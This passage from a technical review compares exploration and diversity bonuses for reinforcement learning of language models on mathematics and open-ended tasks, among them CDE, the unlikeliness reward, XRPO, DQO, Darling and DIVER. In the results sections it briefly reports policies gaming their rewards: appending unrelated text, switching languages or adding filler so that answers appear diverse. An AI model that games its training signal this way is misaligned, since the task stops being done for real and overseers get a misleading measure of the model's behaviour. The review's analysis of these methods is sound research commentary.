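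Tuyls and colleagues give no bonus when every rollout is wrong, because they found that doing so hurt performance. Gao and colleagues do give one in that case, and they report their largest gains on the tasks where it should occur most often. The scale of the bonus may explain the difference. Tuyls and colleagues add theirs before normalisation, which would magnify it even in an all-wrong group, so training would reinforce some wrong answers and discourage others. Gao and colleagues add theirs after normalisation, cap it at 0.5 and never let it become negative.

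## The case for rewarding the model's own uncertainty

After their attempt at hash-based counting failed, Dai and colleagues argued that a language model has already learned to tell familiar patterns from new ones by training on a vast amount of reasoning, so it doesn't need an outside record of what it has produced. A bonus can instead use the model's own probabilities and predictions.

Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE) offers two bonuses. One uses the probabilities of the policy, also called the actor. The other uses the critic, the network PPO uses to estimate reward, so it isn't available with GRPO, which has no critic.

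### Surprise at the sampled response

The actor bonus for a response $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$ is the average surprise per token:

$$B_{\text{actor}}(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

Suppose the policy samples a four-token response whose tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Their surprises are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the bonus is the average, 0.83. If the last two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 instead, the bonus would be 0.13. Dai and colleagues call this a perplexity bonus, although perplexity is strictly the exponential of this average.

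The bonus is capped at a third of the size of the task reward, multiplied by a weight that changes during training, and added to the reward. Correct and wrong answers can both receive it.

To predict the effect, Dai and colleagues analyse an idealised update. Correct answers have a task reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and the new policy maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy. The exact solution is

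$$\pi_{t+1}(o \mid q) = \frac{\pi_t(o \mid q)\, e^{\eta\, \tilde r(q,o)}}{Z(q)}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward including the bonus, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The log-probability of each response therefore changes by $\eta \tilde r - \log Z$. Two correct answers to one question share the same task reward and the same $Z$, so their changes differ only by $\eta$ times the difference between their bonuses. The same is true of two wrong answers.

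If both example responses are correct, and $\eta$ and the bonus weight are 1, the surprising response gets a bonus of 0.33 (the cap) and the familiar one gets 0.13. The update therefore multiplies the odds of the surprising response relative to the familiar one by $e^{0.20}$, or 1.22. The same factor applies if both are wrong, so the confident error becomes less likely relative to the surprising one. The first theorem is the general result that surprising correct answers gain more than familiar ones, and confident wrong answers lose more than less confident ones.

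The theorem follows almost directly from giving a bonus that grows with surprise. It doesn't establish that surprising correct answers are better to learn from. GRPO also differs from the idealised update because it samples only a few responses per question, normalises their rewards within the group and clips large changes.

### Disagreement among value estimates

For the critic bonus, Dai and colleagues give the critic several heads, which are separate output layers on a shared language model. Each head predicts the expected reward from a partial response and is trained on its own random subset of the rollout data. The heads should agree more where data are plentiful, because their predictions then depend less on which examples each head received.

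The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions. Four heads that predict 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce a bonus of 0.22, while four that all predict 0.6 produce none. PPO calculates a separate advantage for each token, so this bonus can favour a particular step in the reasoning, whereas the actor bonus scores the whole response.

The second theorem connects this disagreement to counting. It applies to linear decision processes, in which the reward and the probabilities of the next state are both linear functions of known features $\phi$ of the current state and action. Expected future reward is then linear in the features too, so each head can be a linear regression. The theorem also assumes that the noise in observed rewards is independent, averages zero and is rarely extreme, and that the data cover every direction in feature space. With many heads and enough data, the disagreement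 approaches

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\zeta}{\zeta}}\,\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\zeta$ is the fraction of the data that each head receives, and $\Lambda$ summarises the features of past data, as $\Sigma$ does in the elliptical bonus. The last factor is the square root of that bonus. So in this setting, disagreement among heads measures the same thing as a pseudo-count but doesn't require inverting a large matrix.

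The experiments match the theorem only loosely. If $\zeta = 1$, every head trains on all the data and the formula gives zero, yet Dai and colleagues used that setting in their main runs with two and four heads. The disagreement between heads in those runs must have another cause, perhaps their different starting parameters. Changing $\zeta$ from 0.5 to 1 moved average accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so resampling the data doesn't seem essential. The theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas a language model's features change as it trains.

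Other measurements support the comparison with counts. Average disagreement fell steadily during training, as a count-based bonus would. It was also lower on training questions than on AMC23, a set of competition problems, or GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Gains on competition mathematics

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps on the DAPO-17K mathematics problems. The table shows single-attempt accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 samples per problem except on MATH.

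| Training method | MATH | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| GRPO with actor bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| PPO with 4 critic heads | 87.3 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| PPO with 16 critic heads | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 |

The claimed gain of about three points on AIME is based on these results. The actor bonus added 2.5 points to GRPO on both years' exams, which is less than one extra problem on a 30-problem exam. The critic bonus added between 2.5 and 4 points to PPO with 4 or 16 heads, but PPO started lower than GRPO. Averaged over all four benchmarks, even the best multi-head version scored only slightly higher than plain GRPO. Two heads barely helped, and the gains levelled off after four.

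The effect on coverage is less certain. The actor bonus raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. On AMC23, the main results show a rise from 89.1% to 89.5%, but a second table shows a fall from 91.1% to 89.2% for the same comparison. Dai and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so small differences are hard to interpret.

The actor bonus also worked only when its weight declined. With a constant weight, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as for GRPO, and pass@16 was lower on AMC23 and both AIME exams. A linear decline raised the average to 48.7% and a cosine decline to 49.7%. The best schedule, which gave 50.6%, kept the weight high early in training and then dropped it abruptly. Dai and colleagues conclude that the policy needs strong exploration at first and then time to stabilize.

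A constant reward for surprise keeps rewarding the policy for being uncertain, even about a solution that works, which may explain why its entropy kept fluctuating under the constant weight. The multi-head runs also used a constant weight, but disagreement among critic heads shrinks on its own as data accumulate. The surprise reward's dependence on a schedule supports Takashiro and colleagues' warning about tuning.

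### Confidence that stops tracking correctness

Dai and colleagues found that early in an ordinary GRPO run, correct responses had lower perplexity than wrong ones, so the policy was more confident when it was right. As training continued, the gap shrank and disappeared, which they call calibration collapse. With the actor bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

This matters to anyone who uses a model's confidence to choose among several answers. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Dai and colleagues list such misplaced confidence, alongside poor exploration, as a general failing of RLVR. They suspect the cause is rewarding only the final answer, because a lucky guess then gets the same reward as careful reasoning.

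They attribute the lasting gap to the bonus suppressing confident errors, as the first theorem predicts. But the theorem also predicts that surprising errors lose less probability than confident ones, so the gap could last because the policy makes fewer confident mistakes or because its remaining mistakes are more erratic. Average perplexity can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show calibration in the stricter sense, where answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

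In groups without a correct answer, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reweights the wrong answers according to the model's confidence in them. On MATH, this raised the pass@1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 56.9% to 58.6% and that of Qwen-2.5-3B-Base from 65.9% to 68.5%. The gains at pass@16 were smaller, at 0.6 and 1.2 points, and each comes from a single training run. The model's confidence in its wrong answers can evidently provide a useful training signal, but these results are stronger evidence of better accuracy than of wider coverage.

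### Favouring unlikely correct proofs

Another approach uses the model's probabilities to redistribute credit among correct answers. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) introduced the Unlikeliness method that Tuyls and colleagues compared with their elliptical bonus. The paper focuses on theorem proving in Lean, where a program checks every step of a proof, so a wrong argument can't earn the reward by reaching the right answer.

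He et al. first asked which correct proofs GRPO reinforces. For 800 training problems, they ranked the sampled proofs by their probability before training and checked whether each correct proof had become more likely afterward. Correct proofs that were already likely usually had, while the rarest almost never had. The researchers call this rank bias, and they found it again in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and a small neural network.

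The bias is puzzling because nothing in GRPO's objective favours likely proofs. The objective measures proportional gains in probability, and even a small increase is a large proportional gain for a rare proof. He et al. suspect that the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns the objective into parameter changes.

Rare proofs matter most when a model gets many attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem by a fifth. If the rate was 1 in 512, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 hardly changes. If the rate was 1 in 2, pass@512 was already almost 100%, so it can hardly improve. To improve pass@$k$, training therefore has to make solutions with a probability of around $1/k$ more likely.

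The unlikeliness reward lowers the reward of the more probable correct proofs:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{G - \mathrm{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

$R_i$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and $G$ is the size of the group. The most probable response has rank 0. He and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25. Suppose that in the earlier algebra example the two factoring solutions are the most probable, followed by the graphing solution and then the error. Their rewards change from 1, 1, 1 and 0 to 0.75, 0.81, 0.88 and 0. After normalisation, the graphing solution has the largest advantage. Groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect still produce no update.

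He and colleagues also found that taking more optimisation steps on each batch remedies the problem without changing the reward. Likely proofs reach GRPO's clipping limit first, so later steps act mainly on rare ones. Each extra pass added about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise took about 190 seconds.

They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT in one pass through 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs for each. The model solved 7,707 theorems without training and 7,860 with default GRPO. It solved 8,008 with two passes over each batch, 8,023 with the unlikeliness reward and one pass, and 8,065 with the reward and two passes. On 200 held-out theorems, the reward substantially improved pass@$k$ at large $k$ but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2.

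All the improved versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong as the default. A control run with only the stronger penalty stopped pass@$k$ from falling but hardly raised it above the base model's, so the penalty doesn't explain the gain. However, the extra pass alone recovered most of the improvement on training theorems, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how GRPO optimises its objective.

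In a larger run, the combined method reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on the held-out theorems, compared with 87.5% for the version of the model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. On the standard miniF2F benchmark, it scored slightly lower, at 50.6% against 51.2%. He and colleagues caution that long reasoning traces, with planning and backtracking, may behave differently from their short proofs.

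Training may also preserve rare solutions without identifying them. *CoRPO* (2025) cites work in which penalising wrong answers without reinforcing correct ones improved pass@$k$ at every $k$, while reinforcing only correct answers reduced diversity. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that updates on problems with no observed success can widen coverage.

### Sharpening advantages by sequence novelty

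Bamba, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *XRPO*, leave the reward unchanged and adjust the advantage after GRPO has calculated it. They compute each response's average log-probability per token, $s_i$, and compare it with the group's average, $\bar s$:

$$\eta_i = e^{\,s_i - \bar s}, \qquad A_i^{+} = A_i + \min\{\max\{\lambda(1-\eta_i),\,0\},\; \kappa A_i\}$$

A value of $\eta_i$ below 1 means the response is less likely than usual for its group. Only correct responses can receive the increase. Bamba and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2.5 and $\kappa$ to 0.5, so an advantage can grow by at most half.

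If the average surprises per token in the algebra example are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the group average is 0.4. The graphing solution then has an $\eta$ of 0.90, which increases its advantage by 0.24. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from the unlikeliness reward.

| Response | GRPO | Unlikeliness reward | XRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring, most likely | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
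| Factoring, second | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Graphing | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic error | −1.73 | −1.72 | −1.73 |

The unlikeliness reward from He et al. takes credit from common correct answers, while XRPO only adds credit to unusual ones. The unlikeliness reward also ranks responses by whole-sequence probability, which tends to be lower for longer texts. XRPO uses a per-token average, which removes that direct link to length. The responses XRPO boosted were about 4% longer than the average correct response in their group and 1% shorter than the average response overall.

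XRPO also gives more rollouts to questions with uncertain success rates, and shows the policy two solved examples when all its attempts at a question have failed. In an ablation with Qwen3-1.7B on four mathematics competitions, removing the sharpening lowered average single-attempt accuracy from 37.8% to 34.4% and majority-vote accuracy over 32 samples from 47.5% to 45.0%. Much of the drop in single-attempt accuracy came from AIME 2024, where it fell by 7.3 points, compared with 1.6 to 2.6 points on the other three competitions.

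The ablation doesn't include pass@$k$, so it can't show whether sharpening preserves rare solutions. The complete method led the other methods at every $k$ from 4 to 32. At pass@32, it averaged 65.6% over three competitions, against 63.3% for the next best, but the extra rollouts and solved examples may explain that lead.

Bamba and colleagues also expect sharpening to add a signal in groups with degenerate advantages. Under their formula, it can't do this when every answer is correct, because the limit is then zero.

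### New idea or noise

A response can surprise the model with a new idea, but also with an odd phrase, a detour or a mistake. Older curiosity methods failed for a similar reason. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests several of them in a grid where some cells are permanently unpredictable. Jürgen Schmidhuber's first curiosity method, from 1991, failed completely. His second ended with an average prediction error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random, though random movement was unusually effective because the grid had no obstacles.

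The actor bonus has a version of this weakness. If the policy is equally likely to write "so" or "hence", either word has a surprise of 0.69, however often the policy has used both. Averaging over tokens can also hide a new idea. In a 300-token response with an average surprise of 0.10, replacing one routine token with a decisive one that had a 1% probability raises the average only to about 0.115. Slightly unusual wording throughout the response could easily raise it more.

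In principle, the critic bonus is less likely to reward trivial changes in wording. *CIG* (2026), which studies exploration outside language models, treats disagreement among an ensemble of models as a sign of what they have yet to learn. Critic heads trained on many successes and failures after both "so" and "hence" should agree on their predictions after each word. They may still disagree about incoherent text until they have trained on enough of it.

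Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an unrestrained actor bonus could encourage surprising but low-quality responses, so they cap the bonus and reduce its weight over time. The cap stops a wrong answer from outscoring a correct one, but when every answer in a group is wrong, the bonus alone determines which ones GRPO reinforces. The constant weight failed, which suggests that the danger is real, but the declining schedule limits how long it lasts.

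Bamba and colleagues respond by boosting only correct answers. They argue that a verifier that marks answers only right or wrong can't distinguish a near miss from a poor attempt, so rewarding unlikely failures would amplify noise and could destabilise training. Work by He and colleagues also reweights only correct answers, but uses Lean, which is a stronger filter because it checks the whole proof. When a verifier checks only final answers, a correct response can still be improbable because it includes a pointless detour.

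A valid proof that the model was unlikely to produce may still use a familiar method. He et al. counted the distinct proofs generated during training. With the unlikeliness reward and two passes per batch, the number fell at first and then recovered, while it declined steadily under the other training methods. This is good evidence against collapse onto a few texts, but it does not show that the proofs used different methods, because two distinct proofs can differ only in the order of their steps.

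## The case for rewarding differences among answers to one prompt

A response's probability doesn't show whether the response takes the same approach as others in its group. Researchers who favour diversity bonuses therefore compare the responses to each prompt and reward the group for variety. The within-group penalty that Song and colleagues tried is a simple version that counts repeated final answers. Other methods compare the responses' meanings, their shared wording and equations, or their strategies.

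Some of these researchers value variety for its own sake. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives brainstorming, storytelling and generating scientific hypotheses as examples of tasks where variety is useful. Someone who asks for five story ideas gains little from five versions of the same one. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) adds that users prefer different styles, so a model that gives one standard answer suits only some of them.

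For a mathematics problem with one right answer, the argument for variety is instead that attempts that differ are less likely to fail for the same reason, so a varied group is more likely to include a correct one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested this before they added any bonus. They sampled twice as many rollouts as needed for each problem, then trained one model on the more varied half and another on the less varied half. The first model scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics benchmarks and 2.6 points higher on benchmarks from other fields. During training, it also had fewer problems on which every rollout failed. This is useful evidence because both models had the same reward, but selecting varied rollouts may also have changed the mix of right and wrong answers in each group, which directly affects GRPO.

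### Measuring how far a group spreads out

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues call their method Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). It samples $k$ responses to a prompt, usually four, and a small pretrained network turns each one into an embedding of length 1. The dot product of two embeddings measures their similarity: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. These similarities form a $k \times k$ matrix $L$ with ones on its diagonal. Leaving out the usual KL penalty, training maximises

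$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log\det L(y_{1:k})\right]$$

where $r$ is the quality of response $y_i$ to prompt $x$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on diversity.

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape whose edges are the embeddings. For two responses with similarity $s$, the shape is a parallelogram and the determinant is $1-s^2$. The determinant is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.99 for a similarity of 0.1. Their logarithms are −1.66 and −0.01, so the similar pair gets a large penalty and the dissimilar pair almost none.

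Two identical responses have a determinant of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one near-duplicate could outweigh every other part of the reward. DQO prevents this by adding the identity matrix $I$ to $L$. The determinant for two responses becomes $4-s^2$, and its logarithm is 1.16 at similarity 0.9, 1.38 at similarity 0.1, and 1.10 for identical responses. The addition makes training stable but shrinks the gap between the two example pairs from 1.65 to 0.22.

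A single score for the whole group would give every response the same credit. DQO instead credits each response with the difference it makes:

$$c_i = \log\frac{\det(L(y_{1:k})+I)}{\det(L(y_{-i})+I)}$$

Here $y_{-i}$ is the group without response $i$. In a group of two, removing either response leaves a determinant of 2, so each earns $\log(3.19/2) \approx 0.47$ if their similarity is 0.9, and 0.69 if it is 0.1. In a group of three where two responses have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the third, the similar two earn 0.47 each and the third earns 0.69. The change makes individual updates less noisy without altering the expected update.

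By a standard identity for determinants, this credit is $c_i = \log(1+b_i)$, where $b_i$ is the elliptical bonus of Tuyls and colleagues for response $i$, measured against the rest of the group with $\lambda = 1$. The two methods therefore reward much the same thing during training. They differ mainly in where the vectors come from: DQO uses a separate network, while Tuyls and colleagues use the policy's own hidden states. The identity also implies that no response can receive more than $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large the group is. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues prove a looser limit of $\log(1+k)$. In a group of four, a response identical to the other three still receives 0.22, so the credit varies by less than 0.5.

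### Why average distance can settle on two clusters

A simpler measure would average the distance between every pair of responses, but this can reward a group that contains only two ideas. Suppose distance is one minus the dot product, and two of four responses share one embedding while the other two share the opposite one. Four of the six pairs are at a distance of 2 and the other two are at 0, so the average is 1.33. Four responses at right angles to one another are all at a distance of 1, so their average is 1. The determinant reverses this order, since its logarithm, with the identity matrix added, is 1.61 for the two clusters and 2.77 for the four separate directions.

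Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tested both measures on a small task in which the model recommends a city to visit and gives a brief reason. They sampled 100 recommendations from each trained model.

| Training | Cities recommended (times out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo (97), New York (3) |
| DQO with average distance | New Orleans (48), Asheville (37), Budapest (8), Barcelona (7) |
| DQO with the determinant | Budapest (45), Chiang Mai (22), New Orleans (19), Hanoi (7), seven others (1 each) |

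Average distance produced two dominant cities, as the argument predicts. The determinant produced eleven cities, but three of them account for 86 of the recommendations. The chance that two recommendations name the same city is about 94% for GRPO, 38% for average distance and 29% for the determinant. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a diversity reward, and the choice of measure made a smaller difference. New Orleans and Asheville are both in the American South, so two responses can be far apart in embedding space without differing much in ways a traveller would care about.

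The theory behind DQO describes an ideal policy that chooses whole groups of responses, with probability proportional to a determinant. Each response is represented by a vector whose length reflects its quality and whose direction reflects its meaning, so the determinant is largest for groups of high-quality responses that differ in meaning. But a language model samples each response independently and can't choose the second to complement the first. Training can only approximate the ideal by spreading the policy's probability over several kinds of answer.

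### Deciding which answers count as different

Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (Darling), the method of Li and colleagues, uses a classifier to decide whether two responses are equivalent. For open-ended prompts, the classifier is a small language model that can read up to 8,192 tokens. They trained it on human judgements from NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are. The judgements covered pairs of responses to 1,100 prompts, of which they used 1,000 pairs for training and 100 for testing. The classifier agreed with the human annotators on 78% of the test pairs, more often than GPT-4o and o1-mini did, though both are much larger commercial models.

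Mathematics required a second classifier. Li and colleagues collected solutions from eight models and asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct whether the two solutions in each pair used different strategies. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter embedding model to predict Llama's answers. It matched them on 89% of 200 held-out examples, though a mathematician might judge the pairs differently. The instructions to Llama also defined "different" fairly broadly, so that two solutions with the same general approach counted as different if they differed meaningfully in a crucial step.

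Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, apply a stricter standard. They give a larger language model the problem and all eight rollouts at once and ask it to group the rollouts by main idea, ignoring differences in notation, length and algebraic rearrangement. In their example, $x^2-5x+6=0$, a solution that applies the quadratic formula and writes out $\frac{5\pm\sqrt{25-24}}{2}$ belongs in the same group as one that goes straight to $\frac{5\pm 1}{2}$. A solution that factors the equation as $(x-2)(x-3)=0$ belongs in another group.

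DIVER, the method of Hu, Zhang and colleagues, does not use an additional model. Its textual score uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share. A response's textual score is one minus its average BLEU similarity to the other responses in the group. The equational score is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response, so a solution with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4. A program finds the formulas from the symbols that mark mathematics in the text. In a check on five responses, it found 87 of 95 formulas.

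The equational score is meant to capture the method behind a solution, but it compares formulas as strings. It would treat the two quadratic-formula solutions above as different because one includes a line that the other skips. Hu, Zhang and colleagues defend their scores by showing that the scores rank four trained models for diversity in the same order as two embedding-based measures. But four model averages are a small sample, and wording can also affect embeddings.

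The choice of measure largely determines the cost:

| Method | What counts as different | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| DQO | Embeddings that point in different directions | At most 7% more time per training step |
| Darling | A trained classifier finds that two responses are not equivalent | Labelled pairs, and a classifier that runs during training |
| DIVER | Few shared word sequences, or formulas unique to one response | About 5% more training time than GRPO with looser clipping |
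| Strategy clustering | A larger model assigns the responses to different main ideas | A model of 32 to 72 billion parameters that reads every group |

Li and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge because it would take too much computation during training. Hu, Wang and colleagues do use one, with a 72-billion-parameter judge for one 7-billion-parameter policy and 32-billion-parameter judges for two others. The judge only reads and classifies, so it needs no training. But their longer-reasoning policies can write up to 20,480 tokens per rollout, so the judge may have to read more than 160,000 tokens for a group of eight. Darling's classifier is much smaller, but it compares responses in pairs, and the number of pairs grows from 28 for eight responses to 120 for sixteen.

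### Turning differences into reward

In Darling, a response's diversity is the share of the other responses that the classifier considers different from it. If only two of four jokes share a pun, those two score 2/3 each and the other two score 1 each. Li and colleagues multiply this score by the quality reward, so an unusual answer with zero quality reward earns nothing. They also stop dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, because that division can magnify noise in the quality scores.

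Adding the two scores worked nearly as well as multiplying them. On open-ended prompts, the version that multiplied them averaged 5.49 distinct answers, and the version that added them averaged 5.23. The multiplying version also had a slightly better win rate on one general benchmark, and the two were about equal on creative writing. Li and colleagues prefer multiplication mainly because adding required them to put the scores on a common scale and choose a weight.

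DIVER adds its bonus to the correctness reward only for correct answers, because giving it to wrong ones led to long responses and poor accuracy. The bonus is at most 0.065, compared with 1 for correctness. Like the small elliptical bonus of Tuyls and colleagues, it has most effect when every answer in a group is correct. The bonus reaches its limit at a diversity score of 0.65, and the trained model's responses had an average textual score of 0.70. Many responses may therefore earn the full bonus, in which case it encourages a minimum level of variety but no more.

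Hu, Wang and colleagues leave the reward alone and divide the advantage by a power of the cluster's size:

$$A_i' = \frac{A_i}{f_i^{\alpha}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of rollouts in the group that share response $i$'s strategy, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 1 in the earlier algebra example and the wrong rollout used some other approach, the advantage of each of the two factoring solutions falls from 0.58 to 0.29, while that of the graphing solution stays at 0.58. The two strategies then receive equal total reinforcement, however often the policy sampled each one.

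The formula also divides the negative advantages of wrong answers. If the rollout with the arithmetic error had also tried factoring, its cluster would contain three rollouts and its advantage would shrink from −1.73 to −0.58. If it had tried a strategy that no other rollout used, it would keep the full −1.73. With $\alpha$ at 1, a failed attempt at the unusual strategy would therefore receive three times the penalty of a failed attempt at factoring. That seems undesirable for a method meant to encourage exploration, since the first attempt at a sound but unfamiliar approach may well contain a mistake.

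The three methods also differ when every answer in a group is correct. The method that divides advantages by cluster size then has no effect, because the advantages are all zero, while Darling and DIVER can still favour the more unusual solutions. None of the three rewards variety when every answer is wrong, so they can help with unsolved problems only if variety learned on solved problems carries over.

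### Results on open-ended tasks

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, using a reward model to score the quality of responses. They compared DQO with ordinary PPO and two other ways of encouraging variety, an entropy bonus and a likelihood-based method from He and colleagues. The table shows the average reward-model score of a single response, the best score among ten responses, and the share of four-word sequences that were distinct across ten responses.

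| Method | One response | Best of ten | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.64 |
| Likelihood-based reward | 5.86 | 8.50 | 0.70 |
| Entropy bonus | 4.71 | 7.70 | 0.75 |
| DQO | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.69 |

The entropy bonus produced the most varied wording and the lowest quality, which supports the complaint that randomness is a poor substitute for different ideas. DQO's advantage over the likelihood-based method is small. Its single-response quality score is also uncertain, since a later comparison lists the same settings and diversity scores but a quality of 6.56 instead of 5.92, a difference larger than DQO's gain over PPO. The quality scores come from the kind of reward model used in training, so DQO may have partly learned to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

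Darling's gains are larger. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts and measured quality by its AlpacaEval win rate, which is how often GPT-4o prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. Ordinary GRPO raised the win rate from 31.9% to 48.7% but cut the number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench from 5.28 to 2.08. With Darling, the win rate was 55.2% and the number of distinct answers was 5.49. Darling also beat GRPO on both measures with a 70-billion-parameter model, with a win rate of 80.4% against 73.3% and 4.26 distinct answers against 2.31.

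Li and colleagues take the higher win rates as a sign that rewarding diversity improves exploration and so leads to better answers. But Darling also changes how GRPO normalises rewards, and their ablation makes this interpretation less certain. The table shows the effects of the two changes separately for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
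| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Diversity reward with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Darling (diversity reward without the division) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The diversity reward raised the win rate by less than three points with or without the division, and removing the division raised it by more than three. About half of Darling's gain in quality over GRPO therefore comes from removing the division, not from rewarding diversity. On a separate creative-writing test, plain GRPO without the division scored 68.1%, almost the same as Darling's 68.8%. The gain in variety depends mostly on the diversity reward, but the two changes together increased variety far more than either did alone.

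The number of distinct answers may overstate Darling's diversity somewhat. NoveltyBench uses a classifier trained on the same human judgements as the classifier in Darling's reward, so training rewarded something close to what the benchmark measures. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier in the reward with a count of unshared four-word sequences, the win rate was 53.8% but distinct answers fell to 3.59. Rewarding differences in wording was evidently enough to keep quality high, but it increased variety of meaning much less, at least as NoveltyBench's classifier measures it.

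How many different answers a model gives depends on how "different" is defined. When asked for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet, the original 70-billion-parameter model recommended Amazon all four times. After training with Darling, it recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons, but someone who only wanted the name of a shop would count three different answers.

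### Results on mathematics

On GSM8K, DQO raised accuracy over ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%, while single-attempt accuracy changed little, from 76.8% to 76.3%. An entropy bonus did better on both, with 92.6% and 77.0%, even though its answers had less varied wording. The likelihood-based method produced by far the most varied wording and the worst ten-attempt accuracy, at 80.4%. These models learned from a reward model, even though a program could have checked the answers, because with a verifier alone the policy had learned to add unrelated text after a correct answer, which made its answers look diverse.

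Li and colleagues used a verifier in their mathematics runs and tested on four sets of competition problems released around the same time as their base models, which reduces the risk that the models had already seen the answers. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average pass@1 was 23.4% after GRPO and 26.9% after Darling. Average pass@128 was 50.2% for the base model, 53.4% after GRPO and 61.0% after Darling. With a 14-billion-parameter model, pass@128 was 60.0% after GRPO and 70.2% after Darling. The paper reports that Darling's pass@1 was 1.9 points higher than GRPO's for the larger model, but its detailed results average to a difference of 3.9 points.

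The largest improvement was on the hardest set, from HMMT, a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT. The larger model's pass@128 on it rose from 34.4% to 50.4%, or about five more of the 30 problems. The four-word measure did much worse on mathematics. Its pass@1 was 22.5%, below GRPO's, and its pass@128 was 54.5%. The policy had learned to score well on the measure by switching languages or adding reflections on the problem's difficulty. This comparison is the best evidence that the classifier adds something that counting words can't.

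On mathematics, however, Li and colleagues compared Darling only with GRPO under its standard clipping. To justify its use, a bonus should also beat DAPO's looser clipping, which requires no diversity measure. Hu, Zhang and colleagues made that comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also included Entropy-RL, which restrains updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most, and pass@k training, which rewards success by a set of attempts. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks and on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks, pass@32 on the mathematics benchmarks, and the textual diversity of the responses.

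| Method | Mathematics | Other fields | Pass@32, mathematics | Textual diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser clipping | 40.7 | 55.2 | 67.6 | 0.81 |
| Entropy-RL | 41.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 | 0.55 |
| Pass@k training | 41.5 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 0.44 |
| DIVER with both scores | 43.1 | 58.8 | 70.5 | 0.70 |

DIVER did best on all three measures of accuracy. It reached 43.0 on mathematics and 56.5 in other fields with the equational score alone, compared with 42.3 and 58.4 with the textual score alone. This is consistent with variety in equations helping mainly where equations matter. DIVER also beat looser clipping by 1.5 to 1.7 points on mathematics with three other base models.

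The evidence at larger numbers of attempts comes from fewer problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, DIVER solved 26 of 30 problems (86.7%), the base model and pass@k training each solved 24 (80.0%), and the other two methods each solved 23 (76.7%). On AIME 2025, DIVER solved one more problem than the next best method. Outside mathematics, pass@k comparisons with the looser-clipping method are unreliable because its published results match the base model's exactly at every $k$, probably through a copying error.

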